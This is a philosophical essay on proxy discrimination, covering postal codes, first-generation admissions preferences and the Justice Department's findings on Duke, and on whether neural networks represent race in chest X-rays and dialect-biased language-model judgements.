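One repair is to let the targets of the discriminatory acts at the start of the chain determine what a southern code represents. The code would then present each applicant as a member of the targeted group, and it would be wrong about the 100 white borrowers. By the same rule, the manager's list would be wrong about 4,000 of the 5,000 people now living on his streets. A weaker repair would have the code present an applicant as coming from a place that discrimination shaped. That is true of everyone in the South, so the code would never be wrong, but it would no longer be about anyone's race.

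This repair works best for the list, because the manager chose those streets to exclude Black customers. With the postal code, many people discriminated in many ways, and not all against the same group. The federal surveyors recorded foreign-born residents as well as Black ones, and they often marked neighbourhoods down for immigrants from southern and eastern Europe. Suppose they gave a mostly Italian neighbourhood a low grade, lenders then stayed away, and its houses became cheap. The Italian families moved out decades ago, and people with no connection to Italy moved in because of the prices. On a theory that requires no present correlation, the postal code could be a proxy for being Italian even though hardly anyone who lives there is Italian.

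Hellman's 2023 proposal avoids that result by requiring a correlation. Johnson could avoid it by denying that discrimination against Italians still explains enough about who lives there. She would then need to say when an old cause stops counting, and a present correlation is an obvious sign of whether it still does.

### From a history to a content

Many things have a history without being about any part of it. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but sunburn is not about the sun. A scar from a racist attack exists because of discrimination, but it doesn't represent the victim's race. Johnson therefore needs a further reason to hold that a postal code's history makes it about race.

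Putnam's and Burge's arguments concern what determines the contents of things that already have them, such as the word "water" and the belief about arthritis. Someone could accept externalism completely and still deny that a column in a spreadsheet has any content of the relevant kind, so the arguments alone do not give a reason to think that it does.

A defender of Johnson can reply that a postal code, unlike a scar, is already a symbol. It stands for a delivery area, and a lender's program uses it to sort people, much as a person might use a concept. The defender then has to show that the code can acquire a second content. Words can acquire second meanings through a history of use, as "inner city" did. Some Americans use the phrase to talk about Black neighbourhoods, including ones nowhere near the centre of a city, and a listener can understand it that way even if the speaker did not intend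 it.

The comparison is limited, because the phrase gets that meaning from a community of speakers who keep using and understanding it that way. Perhaps some postal codes have become symbols of race in the same way, as certain addresses are notorious in their cities. But Johnson's theory is meant to cover postal codes that nobody sees that way, in a program that belongs to no community of speakers. In the chain of causes from a covenant in 1940 to a refused loan today, nobody uses the code to communicate about race.

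Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, addresses the same puzzle as Johnson, which she describes as working out when a decision based on a factor correlated with race is a decision based on race. As Hellman reports it, Hu holds that some of the correlations a program finds reveal what it is, socially, to be Black. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of being Black in America, then a lender that refuses people for living there is already acting on race, and the postal code doesn't need to be about anything. This view has an awkward consequence for white residents of such a neighbourhood, who share that part of being Black without being Black. But it connects the lender's decision to race without having to explain how a number comes to represent race.

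Johnson's theory also depends on judgements about which past acts were discrimination. Weinberger, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that causes alone do not settle what counts as a signal for race, and the same seems true of what counts as discrimination. Veteran status was a proxy for sex in Massachusetts only if the armed forces discriminated against women by keeping them out of most positions, and in 1979 many people would have denied that this was discrimination. They could have agreed with Johnson about every cause and effect and still disagreed about whether the state was using a proxy. Johnson also takes the feeling that a case is morally dubious as evidence that it involves a proxy. Hellman thinks this method may confuse what a proxy is with how people should treat it.

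## First-generation students: is "proxy" a moral category?

In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that colleges may not favour applicants because of their race. A college might then begin to favour first-generation applicants, meaning those whose parents have no degree, partly to admit more Black and Latino students. Many people would call first-generation status a proxy for race here, including some who see nothing wrong with the policy. Hellman uses the case to argue that the important question about a proxy is how people should treat it.

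In an invented example, 1,000 Black and 4,000 white applicants to a college have the same grades and test scores, and 40% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white ones are first-generation. The college favors first-generation applicants, admitting half of them and a quarter of the others, without looking at anyone's race. It admits 35% of the Black applicants and 30% of the white ones, whereas a rule that ignored parents' education would have admitted both groups at the same rate. But 400 of the 600 first-generation students it admits are white.

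### The government's position

Both sides could quote the Court's majority opinion, which allowed colleges to consider how race has affected an applicant's life but also repeated a line from 1867 that what "cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* notes that the dissenters pointed out that colleges could still recruit by neutral factors such as whether an applicant's parents went to college. A month before the ruling, a federal appeals court had upheld neutral admissions rules at a selective public high school in Virginia, although opponents claimed that officials had designed them to change the school's racial balance. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2024.

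The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (July 2025), a memorandum by Attorney General Pam Bondi, sets out the current administration's view. She calls a neutral criterion an unlawful proxy if an organization selected it because it correlates with a protected characteristic, or adopted it to help or hurt people with that characteristic. One of her examples is a university that asks job applicants about their "lived experience" as a way of judging their race. She mentions first-generation status only in a list of non-binding "best practices", where she advises against scholarships for first-generation students if the purpose is to increase the number of students from a particular race. The same scholarship would apparently be acceptable if the organization had a different purpose.

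The memorandum is a non-binding outline of the administration's views, according to Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025). Civil rights groups responded that courts, not agencies, have the final say on what the statutes mean, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *What You Need to Know* (2025). In January 2026 the Department of Education dropped its appeal against a ruling that had struck down a separate document, its February 2025 letter on diversity programmes. But in April, Hunton Andrews Kurth's *US Department of Education Voluntarily Dismisses Appeal in DEI Guidance Litigation* (2026) reported that the administration was still pursuing the same aims through Justice Department guidance and investigations of universities. In November the Justice and Education departments withdrew seven civil rights guidance documents, some of them about race-conscious admissions, according to The EDU Ledger's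 *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026).

The most detailed application of the idea so far concerns Duke University's law school. In *United States' April 18, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), a letter dated August 6, Department of Justice officials concluded that the school had discriminated by race in admitting three successive classes. They relied on the 2023 ruling and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits recipients of federal money from discriminating by race, and did not cite the memorandum. Duke stated in its published policy that reviewers did not see applicants' race, but in its guidance it told them to consider background factors such as first-generation status when they read weaker academic records. The officials inferred from internal emails and memos that Duke wanted these factors to keep its classes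 racially diverse, and that the factors "operated as material race-related proxies".

Duke responded that it was reviewing the letter and committed to following the law, according to Associated Press' *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026). The letter is an accusation, not a court ruling, as LCW's *Internal Admissions Materials And Applicant Data* (2026) notes.

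The department also reports that in 2025 a Black applicant to Duke was roughly 3.5 times as likely to be admitted as an Asian applicant with similar grades and test scores. A preference for first-generation students can produce a racial gap without anyone seeing an applicant's race, as at the invented college, but it is unlikely to produce one that large. If the preference were the only cause, first-generation students would have to be more than 3.5 times as common among the Black applicants as among comparable Asian ones. The department argues that race-neutral factors cannot explain the gap. If that is right, most of the gap had another cause, perhaps what applicants wrote about race in their essays. The figure would then be better evidence that Duke used race directly than that it used first-generation status as a proxy.

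### What the three accounts imply

On the intention account, first-generation status is a proxy for race at the imagined college because the college chose it partly to select by race. Hellman finds it unclear whether such an intention is enough to make a feature a proxy under American law. The test in the veterans' case concerned a policy's *adverse* effects on a group, and the college could say that it wants to admit more Black and Latino students and merely accepts that this leaves fewer places for others. An opponent could reply that when the number of places is fixed, helping one group and holding back the rest are the same act.

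The answer under the statistical account depends on what the college is looking for. If it wants determined students, and first-generation students of every race tend to be more determined than classmates with the same grades, then first-generation status is useful apart from race and is not a proxy for it under the strict version of Prince and Schwarcz's test. If the college wants a racially diverse class, the status is useful only because of its link to race, so it counts as a proxy.

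Johnson's theory makes the college's purpose irrelevant. A college that adopted the same preference to help poor families, without considering race, would be using the same proxy. Past discrimination probably explains why many Black and Latino parents have no degree, so it helps explain whom the preference picks out. But that discrimination does not explain why the 400 white first-generation students are among those admitted, so it is uncertain whether Johnson would think it explains enough.

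### Standing in for an absent voter

Hellman accepts all three accounts as descriptions of how people use the word. She doubts that anything could show one of them to be right, because "proxy" is a concept people use to make sense of the world, not a thing they could examine. She thinks that when writers test an account on examples, their readers are usually answering a moral question instead. A reader who feels that the Facebook group is a proxy for the gene is judging that an insurer should not charge people for belonging to the group, just as it should not charge them for carrying the gene.

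Hellman therefore distinguishes a descriptive sense of "proxy" from a normative one. P is a normative proxy for S if people should treat P as if it were S when they evaluate a decision. Anyone who uses P must then justify it as they would have to justify using S. They can occasionally do so, which means that using a normative proxy is not always wrong. A supporter of the ruling in the veterans' case could consistently say that veteran status was a descriptive proxy for sex, since nearly all veterans were men, but not a normative one, since Massachusetts did not adopt the preference to exclude women.

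She compares this with voting. Sarah belongs to a club whose rules let absent members vote by proxy, and she signs a form naming Paul. Paul is her proxy whether or not he resembles her or usually agrees with her. The intention that matters is Sarah's, since she is the person he stands in for. On the intention account of discrimination, the decision-maker's intention counts instead, and nobody asks the people whom the proxy is supposed to represent.

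Hellman then changes the rules so that the club's president picks the proxy and Sarah has no control over how the proxy votes. The rules still say that this person votes in her place, so in one sense there is a proxy. But if a vote matters because it is the voter's own choice, nobody should treat the president's pick as if they were Sarah. Hellman admits that the answer is less clear if the president picks someone who shares Sarah's opinions, because some people think voting is meant to serve voters' interests, not their autonomy. We therefore can't tell who counts as a voting proxy in the normative sense without knowing what voting is for.

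Hellman argues that the normative sense of "proxy" in discrimination likewise depends on what discrimination is, including whether it concerns a person's reasons or the causes of what they do. It also depends on why some attributes are protected. She thinks the hard proxy problem is hard because people disagree about both.

### Hellman's verdict on admissions

Hellman favours causes over reasons. She also holds that race and sex are protected because of what treating people differently on those grounds expresses. Refusing people whose surnames begin with a certain letter would be silly, but refusing people because they are Black is more likely to demean them. A feature is therefore a normative proxy for race only if race helps to cause the treatment and using the feature expresses something similar to what using race would express.

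By this standard, first-generation status is not a normative proxy for race. Hellman thinks favouring first-generation students is much less likely to denigrate those it selects than favouring people by race. The college's purpose makes no difference, because an intention is only one of the ways race can cause an outcome. Attendance at Wellesley is a normative proxy for sex, because people know it as a women's college, and turning away its graduates expresses much the same thing as turning away women. Postal code falls in between. It is very different from race, but many people know that lenders once used neighbourhoods to exclude Black customers, and that knowledge affects what it now means to refuse someone because of an address. Hellman adds that this history matters only because people are aware of it, whereas in Johnson's theory it matters even if everyone has forgotten it.

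Someone with a different view of why race is protected will reach a different verdict. If race is protected because institutions should not sort people by race for any purpose, it matters a great deal that the college chose first-generation status to sort them that way. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Justice Department's civil rights division, seems to take this view. The Associated Press quoted her as saying that Duke does not get "a free pass" to discriminate because it thinks its intentions are good. She and Hellman could agree on every fact about an admissions office and still disagree about whether it used a proxy. This fits Hellman's diagnosis of the dispute, but it does not show that Hellman's answer is better.

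Features with no public meaning are a problem for her answer. One example is the combination of supermarket and phone company in the invented city of North and South. Refusing people because of where they buy groceries and which phone company they use expresses nothing about race, so the combination would not be a normative proxy, even though it is a better guide to race than postal code whenever the two features agree. Hellman might say that refusing people on this basis would come to express contempt once the public found out. But a feature's status would then depend on publicity, and machine learning tends to find combinations that nobody ever hears about.

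Her definition of discrimination is also in tension with her treatment of these cases. She says that a person discriminates on the basis of S when their *perception* of another person's S causes them to treat that person worse. Nobody at a lender with a race-blind model perceives an applicant's race. When she discusses Wellesley, however, she asks only whether sex is causally related to attending the college and whether attending is causally related to the treatment. Her account needs this looser condition to cover machine learning.

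### Moral unease as evidence

Johnson's question sounds descriptive, but she treats moral unease about a case as evidence that it involves a proxy. Hellman objects that this unease may come from something other than aboutness. If a case feels dubious because the reader thinks it is wrong to treat people that way on the basis of P, Johnson may have built a theory of normative proxies when she thought she was describing how features get their content.

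Johnson anticipated the worry. In a passage Hellman quotes, she describes inferring a robust connection with the protected class from moral unease as a heuristic, "not infallible" but useful because people's intuitions are strongest in such cases.

This is a reasonable defence of moral unease as a way to find examples. It also allows for cases that trouble nobody. A health service might use the southern postal code to decide where to offer free check-ups, and the code could still be about race by Johnson's definition. Her theory is therefore more than a restatement of the feelings she started from, and Hellman's objection does not show that it is false.

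The defence is weaker when Johnson needs evidence for her theory over its rivals. A birdwatcher can use a song to find a rare bird because she can then look at the bird. Johnson has not said how to check whether a postal code is about race without relying on the theory she is trying to support. People's strong intuitions do not help, since they could be intuitions about fairness.

Charging members of the Facebook group more feels at least as dubious as refusing people by postal code, so the heuristic implies that the group has a robust connection to people with the gene. It does have one, but not the kind Johnson's definition requires. She can say that the heuristic fails here, but then she needs another way to tell when it fails.

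First-generation preferences are an even harder case for the method. Officials at the Justice Department are uneasy about what Duke did, while Hellman sees no reason to treat the imagined preference like the use of race. If unease indicates what a feature is about, first-generation status would seem to be about race to the officials but not to Hellman. But if a proxy really has content, that content should not depend on the politics of the person judging it, just as whether a map is of Lisbon does not depend on the politics of the person reading it.

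Hellman also says that there are no criteria for choosing among the descriptive accounts, which is more doubtful. People once used "weight" for what physicists now separate into weight and mass. Physicists made the distinction because the two quantities explained different things, not on moral grounds. A theory of proxies could likewise be justified by what it explains, such as how a model can be wrong about an applicant's race and not merely unlucky in its predictions. Johnson's question of whether a postal code is about race may have an answer of this kind, however people use "proxy". Hellman allows for this possibility and says only that the descriptive concept is "less interesting". She is right that an answer would not settle how to treat a lender, because the same postal code could be about race for both the lender and the health service.

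### Is it a proxy, or part of race?

The argument so far has treated first-generation status and postal code as separate from race, but Hu does not. Many philosophers are constructivists about race, meaning they think societies, not biology, create racial categories. A constructivist could still hold that a woman is Black because others classify her as Black, and that her address and her parents' schooling are separate facts that only correlate with her race. On Hu's "thick" constructivism, some of those facts are part of being Black, so a program that responds to them is not using a stand-in for race.

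Hellman illustrates the difference with an employer who refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair. It would be odd to say that the employer uses the wheelchair as a clue to a separate fact, the applicant's disability, because for many people needing a wheelchair is a large part of their disability. But many disabled people do not use one, and a man with a broken leg may use one for a month. A federal appeals court gave the same example in 1992 and wrote that one could argue it was "constructive" disparate treatment. In law, "constructive" means that a court treats something as a thing it may not strictly be, which is very close to Hellman's normative sense of "proxy".

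Hu thinks we have to settle what race is before we can say whether an algorithm discriminates by race. Hellman replies that in practice we can often skip the question. If wheelchair use is part of disability, the employer discriminates by disability. If it is a normative proxy for disability, people should treat him as if he did, so he owes the same justification either way.

That works only when the two descriptions lead to the same treatment, and Hellman concedes that sometimes they will not, as may be the case with first-generation status. Suppose that having parents whom segregation kept out of college is part of what it is to be Black in America. A preference for first-generation students would then be partly a preference by race, and the 2023 ruling might forbid it even at a college that cared only about poverty. On Hellman's account, first-generation status is not a normative proxy,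 so the ruling would not apply. A view like Hu's counts against the lender who uses postal codes, but it could also count against a policy that many of that lender's critics support. A thick constructivist could answer that having parents without degrees is too common among people of every race to be part of being Black. That seems plausible, but it means deciding separately for each feature whether it is part of what race is.

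The ruling depends on a similar distinction. A college may give credit for the courage an applicant showed in facing racism, but not for the applicant's race. If facing racism is part of what it is to be Black, the permitted reason and the forbidden one overlap.

### When a model finds a perfect proxy

First-generation status is a weak predictor of race. *Learning to Discriminate* (Davies and Douglas 2020) considers the opposite extreme, a perfect proxy for race, in programs that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. These predictions can lead a judge to impose a longer sentence. Older programs use a short list of hand-picked variables, such as age, marital status and history of alcohol abuse. A machine learning program with far more data might find a perfect proxy, which the paper defines as a combination of variables that captures the whole correlation between race and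 recorded reoffending. Adding race to a program that used this proxy would change nobody's risk classification.

They leave open whether using a perfect proxy for race is literally racial discrimination. It is not if the concept of race has to play some part in the process, but it may be if race only has to cause the features the program uses. They ask instead whether using a perfect proxy is as *wrong* as using race openly, and whether it is worse than using an imperfect one. Their answer, like Hellman's, depends on what makes discrimination wrong.

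One explanation is that discrimination penalizes people for something they cannot control. This does little to distinguish the three kinds of program, since all three normally use other things offenders cannot control, such as their age or their parents' crimes. Another explanation is that discrimination means judging people by a crude category when finer information is available. That counts against the older programs more than the newer ones, and it does not clearly distinguish using a perfect proxy from using race openly.

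Explanations that appeal to bad outcomes are more promising. Davies and Douglas describe a group whose members have committed more crimes because past oppression gave them stronger incentives to do so. Longer sentences for that group make the old injustice more harmful. A program with a perfect proxy classifies every offender as it would with a race field, so it adds just as much to this harm if judges respond in the same way. Some other harms depend on what people know. Open racial profiling can humiliate its targets and make them distrust the state, and an unnoticed proxy may do less of this. Davies and Douglas conclude that on some explanations a perfect proxy is worse than an imperfect one, and on some it is plausibly as wrong as explicit racial profiling.

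Davies and Douglas's definition covers more than disguised race fields, however. In the invented city of East and West, Black and white borrowers with the same postal code defaulted at the same rate, so adding a race field would not improve the lender's predictions. Postal code there is a perfect proxy for race by their definition, but not a proxy at all by Prince and Schwarcz's strict test. Davies and Douglas in effect reverse that test, holding the other variables fixed and checking whether race still improves the predictions. A perfect proxy could therefore be a disguised race field, or an accurate record of unemployment and poverty, if those explain why the groups reoffend at different rates.

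An explanation based only on who receives which sentence cannot distinguish between these. It also implies that a state that already used such a program would do no further wrong by adding a race field, since no sentence would change. On Hellman's view, adding it would matter a great deal, because the state would then be openly counting race against people.

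## Race in chest X-rays: when does a network represent an attribute it was never given?

Johnson's theory also allows for a program that explicitly represents race even though nobody gave it a race field. Medical imaging is a good place to look for one because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of X-rays along with patients' recorded race, and researchers can inspect the networks they train on these images.

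### Reading race from an image

Doctors generally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to do it, using nine collections of images labelled with patients' self-reported race. Three collections contained chest X-rays, from about 53,000, 65,000 and 91,000 patients. The rest contained chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

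The researchers measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a network gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1. On chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 when the test and training images came from the same collection, and 0.96 to 0.98 when they came from different ones. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for whole CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

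Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were responding to. They predicted race from a suspected source alone, or removed it from the images and retested the networks.

| Suspected source | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | at most 0.61 |
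| Several patient traits together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body build | at most 0.65 |
| Disease | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Dense bone | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |

None of these sources comes close to explaining the result. No single part of the image explains it either, since the networks could usually predict race almost as well from a ninth of an X-ray as from the whole. They also kept their accuracy on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. But when the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, so disease may have contributed more than the other tests suggest. The researchers also allow that many weak clues could together account for part of the signal.

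*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos but race much less well, and that their race predictions did not carry over reliably to other institutions. The networks seemed to infer race from known differences between patient groups. Whatever makes race so easy to predict from a chest X-ray is therefore not equally available in every kind of medical image.

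More recent work examines general-purpose models, known as foundation models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared one such model with board-certified radiologists. The model's internal states contained more information about patients' race than the radiologists could identify from the images, and the accuracy of its diagnoses varied more between groups of patients than theirs did.

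### How a probe works

Gichoya's networks had race labels to learn from. A network trained to detect disease has none, so finding out whether it has picked up race takes an extra instrument, called a probe. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network to detect disease from X-rays, without giving it anyone's race.
2. Freeze the network, so that nothing in it can change any more.
3. Run X-rays through it and record the numbers in its last internal layer, just before it produces a diagnosis. One common network has 1,024 of them.
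4. Train a separate, simple classifier, the probe, to predict each patient's recorded race from these numbers.
5. Test the probe on patients it has not seen.

If the probe does much better than chance, race can be decoded from the network. But the probe was trained on race labels the network never had, and it may combine the numbers in a way the network does not.

Suppose two detectors look for fluid around the lungs, and each has only two numbers in its last layer. One, "fluid", is high when the X-ray shows fluid. The other, "texture", averages 0.8 for Black patients and 0.2 for white ones. Detector A's risk score is the fluid number, and detector B's is the fluid number plus 0.2 times the texture number. A probe would decode race equally well from both last layers, because both contain the texture number, but only B's scores depend on that number.

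To tell A from B, an investigator has to change something. Suppose she sets texture to 0.5 for every patient. A's scores stay the same, while B's fall by an average of 0.06 for Black patients and rise by 0.06 for white ones.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021; journal version 2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues showed that a successful probe can mean little. They trained probes for race on four networks, using X-rays from 42,884 patients. Two were disease detectors, one of which was trained only on white patients. The third was trained only on everyday photographs, and the fourth was untrained, with random numbers for its internal settings.

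| What the network had trained on | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black | AUC, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of white patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The network trained on photographs cannot have learned anything about race in X-rays, yet the probe detected race as well with it as with the disease detectors. The information is in the X-ray, and much of it remains after almost any processing. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses race. They were responding to Gichoya's team, who had run a similar test on disease detectors and inferred that such networks probably use cues about race in their decisions.

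### Do disease detectors use race?

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that X-ray classifiers wrongly labelled patients from under-served groups as healthy more often than other patients. If a network can detect race and also treats races differently, there is reason to suspect that it uses race in its diagnoses, though these two facts do not prove it.

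Glocker and colleagues looked for other explanations first. In one of their two collections, the detector wrongly cleared sick Black patients about three percentage points more often than sick patients overall. The Black patients in the test data were also younger and had different rates of disease. This gap disappeared when the researchers resampled the test data to balance race, age and disease. However, the detectors still performed differently on Black patients when checking for fluid around the lungs.

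The researchers also trained a network to predict race, sex and disease at once, and looked at the main directions in which its internal numbers varied. Disease showed up mostly along one direction and race along others, as if texture and fluid were separate numbers and the diagnosis depended on fluid. They saw no obvious pattern by race in the ordinary detector. But statistical tests found some associations between race and the detectors' outputs, and a plot can miss a weak effect. Glocker and colleagues therefore say only that they found no strong evidence that the detectors use race.

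Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported less reassuring results in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 detectors on X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the disease, the training method and the settings. For each detector, they measured how well a probe could decode a patient's race, sex or age, and how much the error rate differed between groups. The better the probe did, the larger the difference tended to be. Among detectors of fluid around the lungs, how well race could be decoded had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap in error rate between Black and white patients.

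This is better evidence of use than a single successful probe, but it is still a correlation across detectors. A training setting that makes race easier to decode might separately make errors more uneven. Yang and colleagues note that a network can encode demographic information without using it. Their stronger evidence comes from training methods that penalize a network when another program can recover the patient's group from its internal numbers. These methods could close the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy, and one of them also left the smallest gaps, on average, on images from elsewhere. But the penalty changes the whole network, so it does not isolate the contribution of race.

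The most direct test so far is *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, June 2026). Using six frozen networks and 230,697 X-rays from the same Boston hospital, they trained simple classifiers to detect ten findings from the networks' internal numbers. They then subtracted the part of those numbers that a straight-line formula could predict from a patient attribute, such as race, and retrained the classifiers. If the attribute had been helping, accuracy should fall.

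| Attribute | How decodable (AUC) | Fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to decode than race, but removing it reduced accuracy about twelve times as much. The loss depended mainly on how strongly an attribute was associated with the findings in the hospital's records, which explained about half of the variation. Race was only weakly associated with most of these findings, so it could add little to the classifiers' accuracy. A lender's data may be quite different, since race can predict repayment fairly well when the model lacks information about wealth.

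The classifiers were nonetheless more accurate for some racial groups than for others, with an average AUC gap of 0.069 across nine networks. Removing race from the six barely reduced the gap, from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues think the gap reflects differences between the groups in how often findings occur and how they look on an X-ray. If so, people were wrong to blame the gap on the representation of race, at least in these networks. CheXzero, one of the nine and the main example in an earlier study of demographic bias, showed the same pattern.

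The test has limits. It removes only what a linear formula can capture, and a more flexible probe could still decode race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91. Four of the six networks had been trained on everyday photographs, whereas hospitals commonly use networks trained further for the task. A small loss of accuracy also shows only that race did little to improve accuracy. Detector B might add 0.2 times texture to its scores without becoming more accurate. Removing texture would then leave its accuracy unchanged, even though B had been scoring Black patients higher.

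### Harding's three conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a way to decide when such internal numbers represent something. She wrote mainly about language models but meant her arguments to apply to many kinds of neural network. On her proposal, a pattern of internal activity represents a property if it meets three conditions:

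- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property in a particular case.

Harding took these from widely shared ideas in the philosophy of cognitive science, and her main aim was to make them testable. She does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

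Gichoya's race detectors meet all three conditions fairly easily. Their internal numbers carry information about race, their output depends on it, and they sometimes classify a white patient as Black. But they learned from race labels, so we would expect them to represent race. It is harder to tell whether the disease detectors do.

Harding counts the information condition as met if someone can train a successful probe. Disease detectors meet it, but so does the network trained on photographs, and even the untrained network if the threshold for success is low enough. Meeting the condition is therefore very weak evidence that a disease detector represents race.

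To test for use, Harding would reduce the information about race in the network's internal numbers, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the system's output got worse. Reducing the information is difficult because nobody knows how the rest of the network uses the numbers, so she proposes reducing it for every probe that could plausibly stand in for the way the network uses them. Leaving everything else unchanged is difficult because the same numbers may also carry information about other things, such as age. Kim's experiment is close to this test, but it retrains the classifiers after the removal, whereas Harding would keep the rest of the system fixed. Nobody has yet shown that disease detectors meet the use condition for race, and Kim's results suggest that many do not.

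Harding's requirement that the output get *worse* is also a problem for anyone worried about discrimination. If relying on texture made B no more accurate, removing texture would not worsen its output overall, and B might not count as using race. Her condition suits her purpose of explaining how a system succeeds at a task. An auditor would do better to look for any change in the scores, whether or not it makes them less accurate.

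Whether a detector misrepresents a patient's race depends on how it uses the texture number. When a probe reads the numbers in detector A and classifies a white patient as Black, the mistake is the probe's, since A does nothing with the texture number. Detector B adds 0.18 to the score of a white patient with a texture of 0.9, about as much as it adds for a typical Black patient, so if texture represents race, B has misrepresented hers.

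But texture might instead represent some feature of the chest that is more common among Black patients, in which case B was right about her. This is the frog's problem again, with race and the unknown feature in place of the fly and the small dark thing. Harding's conditions do not solve it, because the investigator chooses the property to test for, and a number that meets them for race may also meet them for the other feature. B's mistakes might help to decide between the two. If adding 0.18 makes B's diagnosis more accurate for white patients with high texture, as it does for Black patients, the chest feature is the better candidate. If it leads to errors with these white patients, that favours race.

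*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like Harding's for information and use, but argues that a test for representation need not include the possibility of error, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The disagreement about misrepresentation hardly matters yet for the X-ray detectors, because the evidence for use is too weak.

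### Are the pixels proxies?

On Johnson's definition, a pattern of pixels is a proxy for race if discrimination explains why using it selects the people it does. Whether a pattern meets that definition therefore depends on why X-rays of Black and white patients differ, which nobody knows.

Gichoya and colleagues considered whether social conditions might be the cause. If hardship or dangerous work had marked people's bodies over time, the networks should detect race more accurately in older patients than in younger ones, or in one sex than in the other. The team found no appreciable difference by age or sex. This counts only slightly against a social cause, because harm before birth or in childhood would be visible at every later age, and with an AUC already close to 1 the networks had little room to do better on older patients.

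If the signal has nothing to do with discrimination, the pixels are not proxies for race on Johnson's theory, however accurately they reveal it. A network could still represent race by combining them, and a hospital that used such a network to decide whom to treat could be discriminating in Johnson's ordinary sense without using a proxy. This is an inference from her definition and the imaging results, and neither Johnson nor the researchers make it.

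Several kinds of evidence could overturn this conclusion. Someone might identify the feature the networks respond to and trace it to polluted neighbourhoods, bad housing or poor medical care, all of which discrimination can cause. Researchers could also test whether networks identify the race of Black Americans who grew up in segregated cities more easily than that of recent Black immigrants of the same age. A large difference would make the signal look like a product of American history, while equal accuracy would make that explanation less likely.

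Discrimination could also enter through the diagnoses, as it entered the bank manager's list through his choice of streets. Disease detectors learn from labels that often come from radiologists' reports. If doctors had examined Black patients less carefully and so overlooked fluid in their lungs, a network trained on the reports could learn to give lower scores to X-rays with high texture. Discrimination would then explain why the network picks out those patients, even if the texture had a cause unrelated to discrimination. Johnson's definition seems broad enough to make the pixels a proxy in that case. Glocker and colleagues mention systematic misdiagnosis of some groups as a possible source of error that resampling cannot correct. To check for it, researchers could have radiologists who did not know the patients' race label the X-rays again, then see whether a network trained on the new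 labels still gave texture any weight.

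## Dialect and language models: do AI systems represent?

Text can reveal a writer's race without mentioning it. Many Black Americans speak or write African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested whether language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, produce harsher judgments of people when they use this dialect (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024).

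The researchers adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers. They used an existing dataset of 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" is translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities the model gave to words like "intelligent" and "lazy". Because people who speak different dialects tend to write about different things, the researchers repeated the test with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, and the overall results were similar.

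The study tested twelve models. In a hypothetical trial for an unspecified crime, where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% of the time for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Dialect alone changed the models' judgements, but the percentages do not predict real verdicts because no court decides cases this way.

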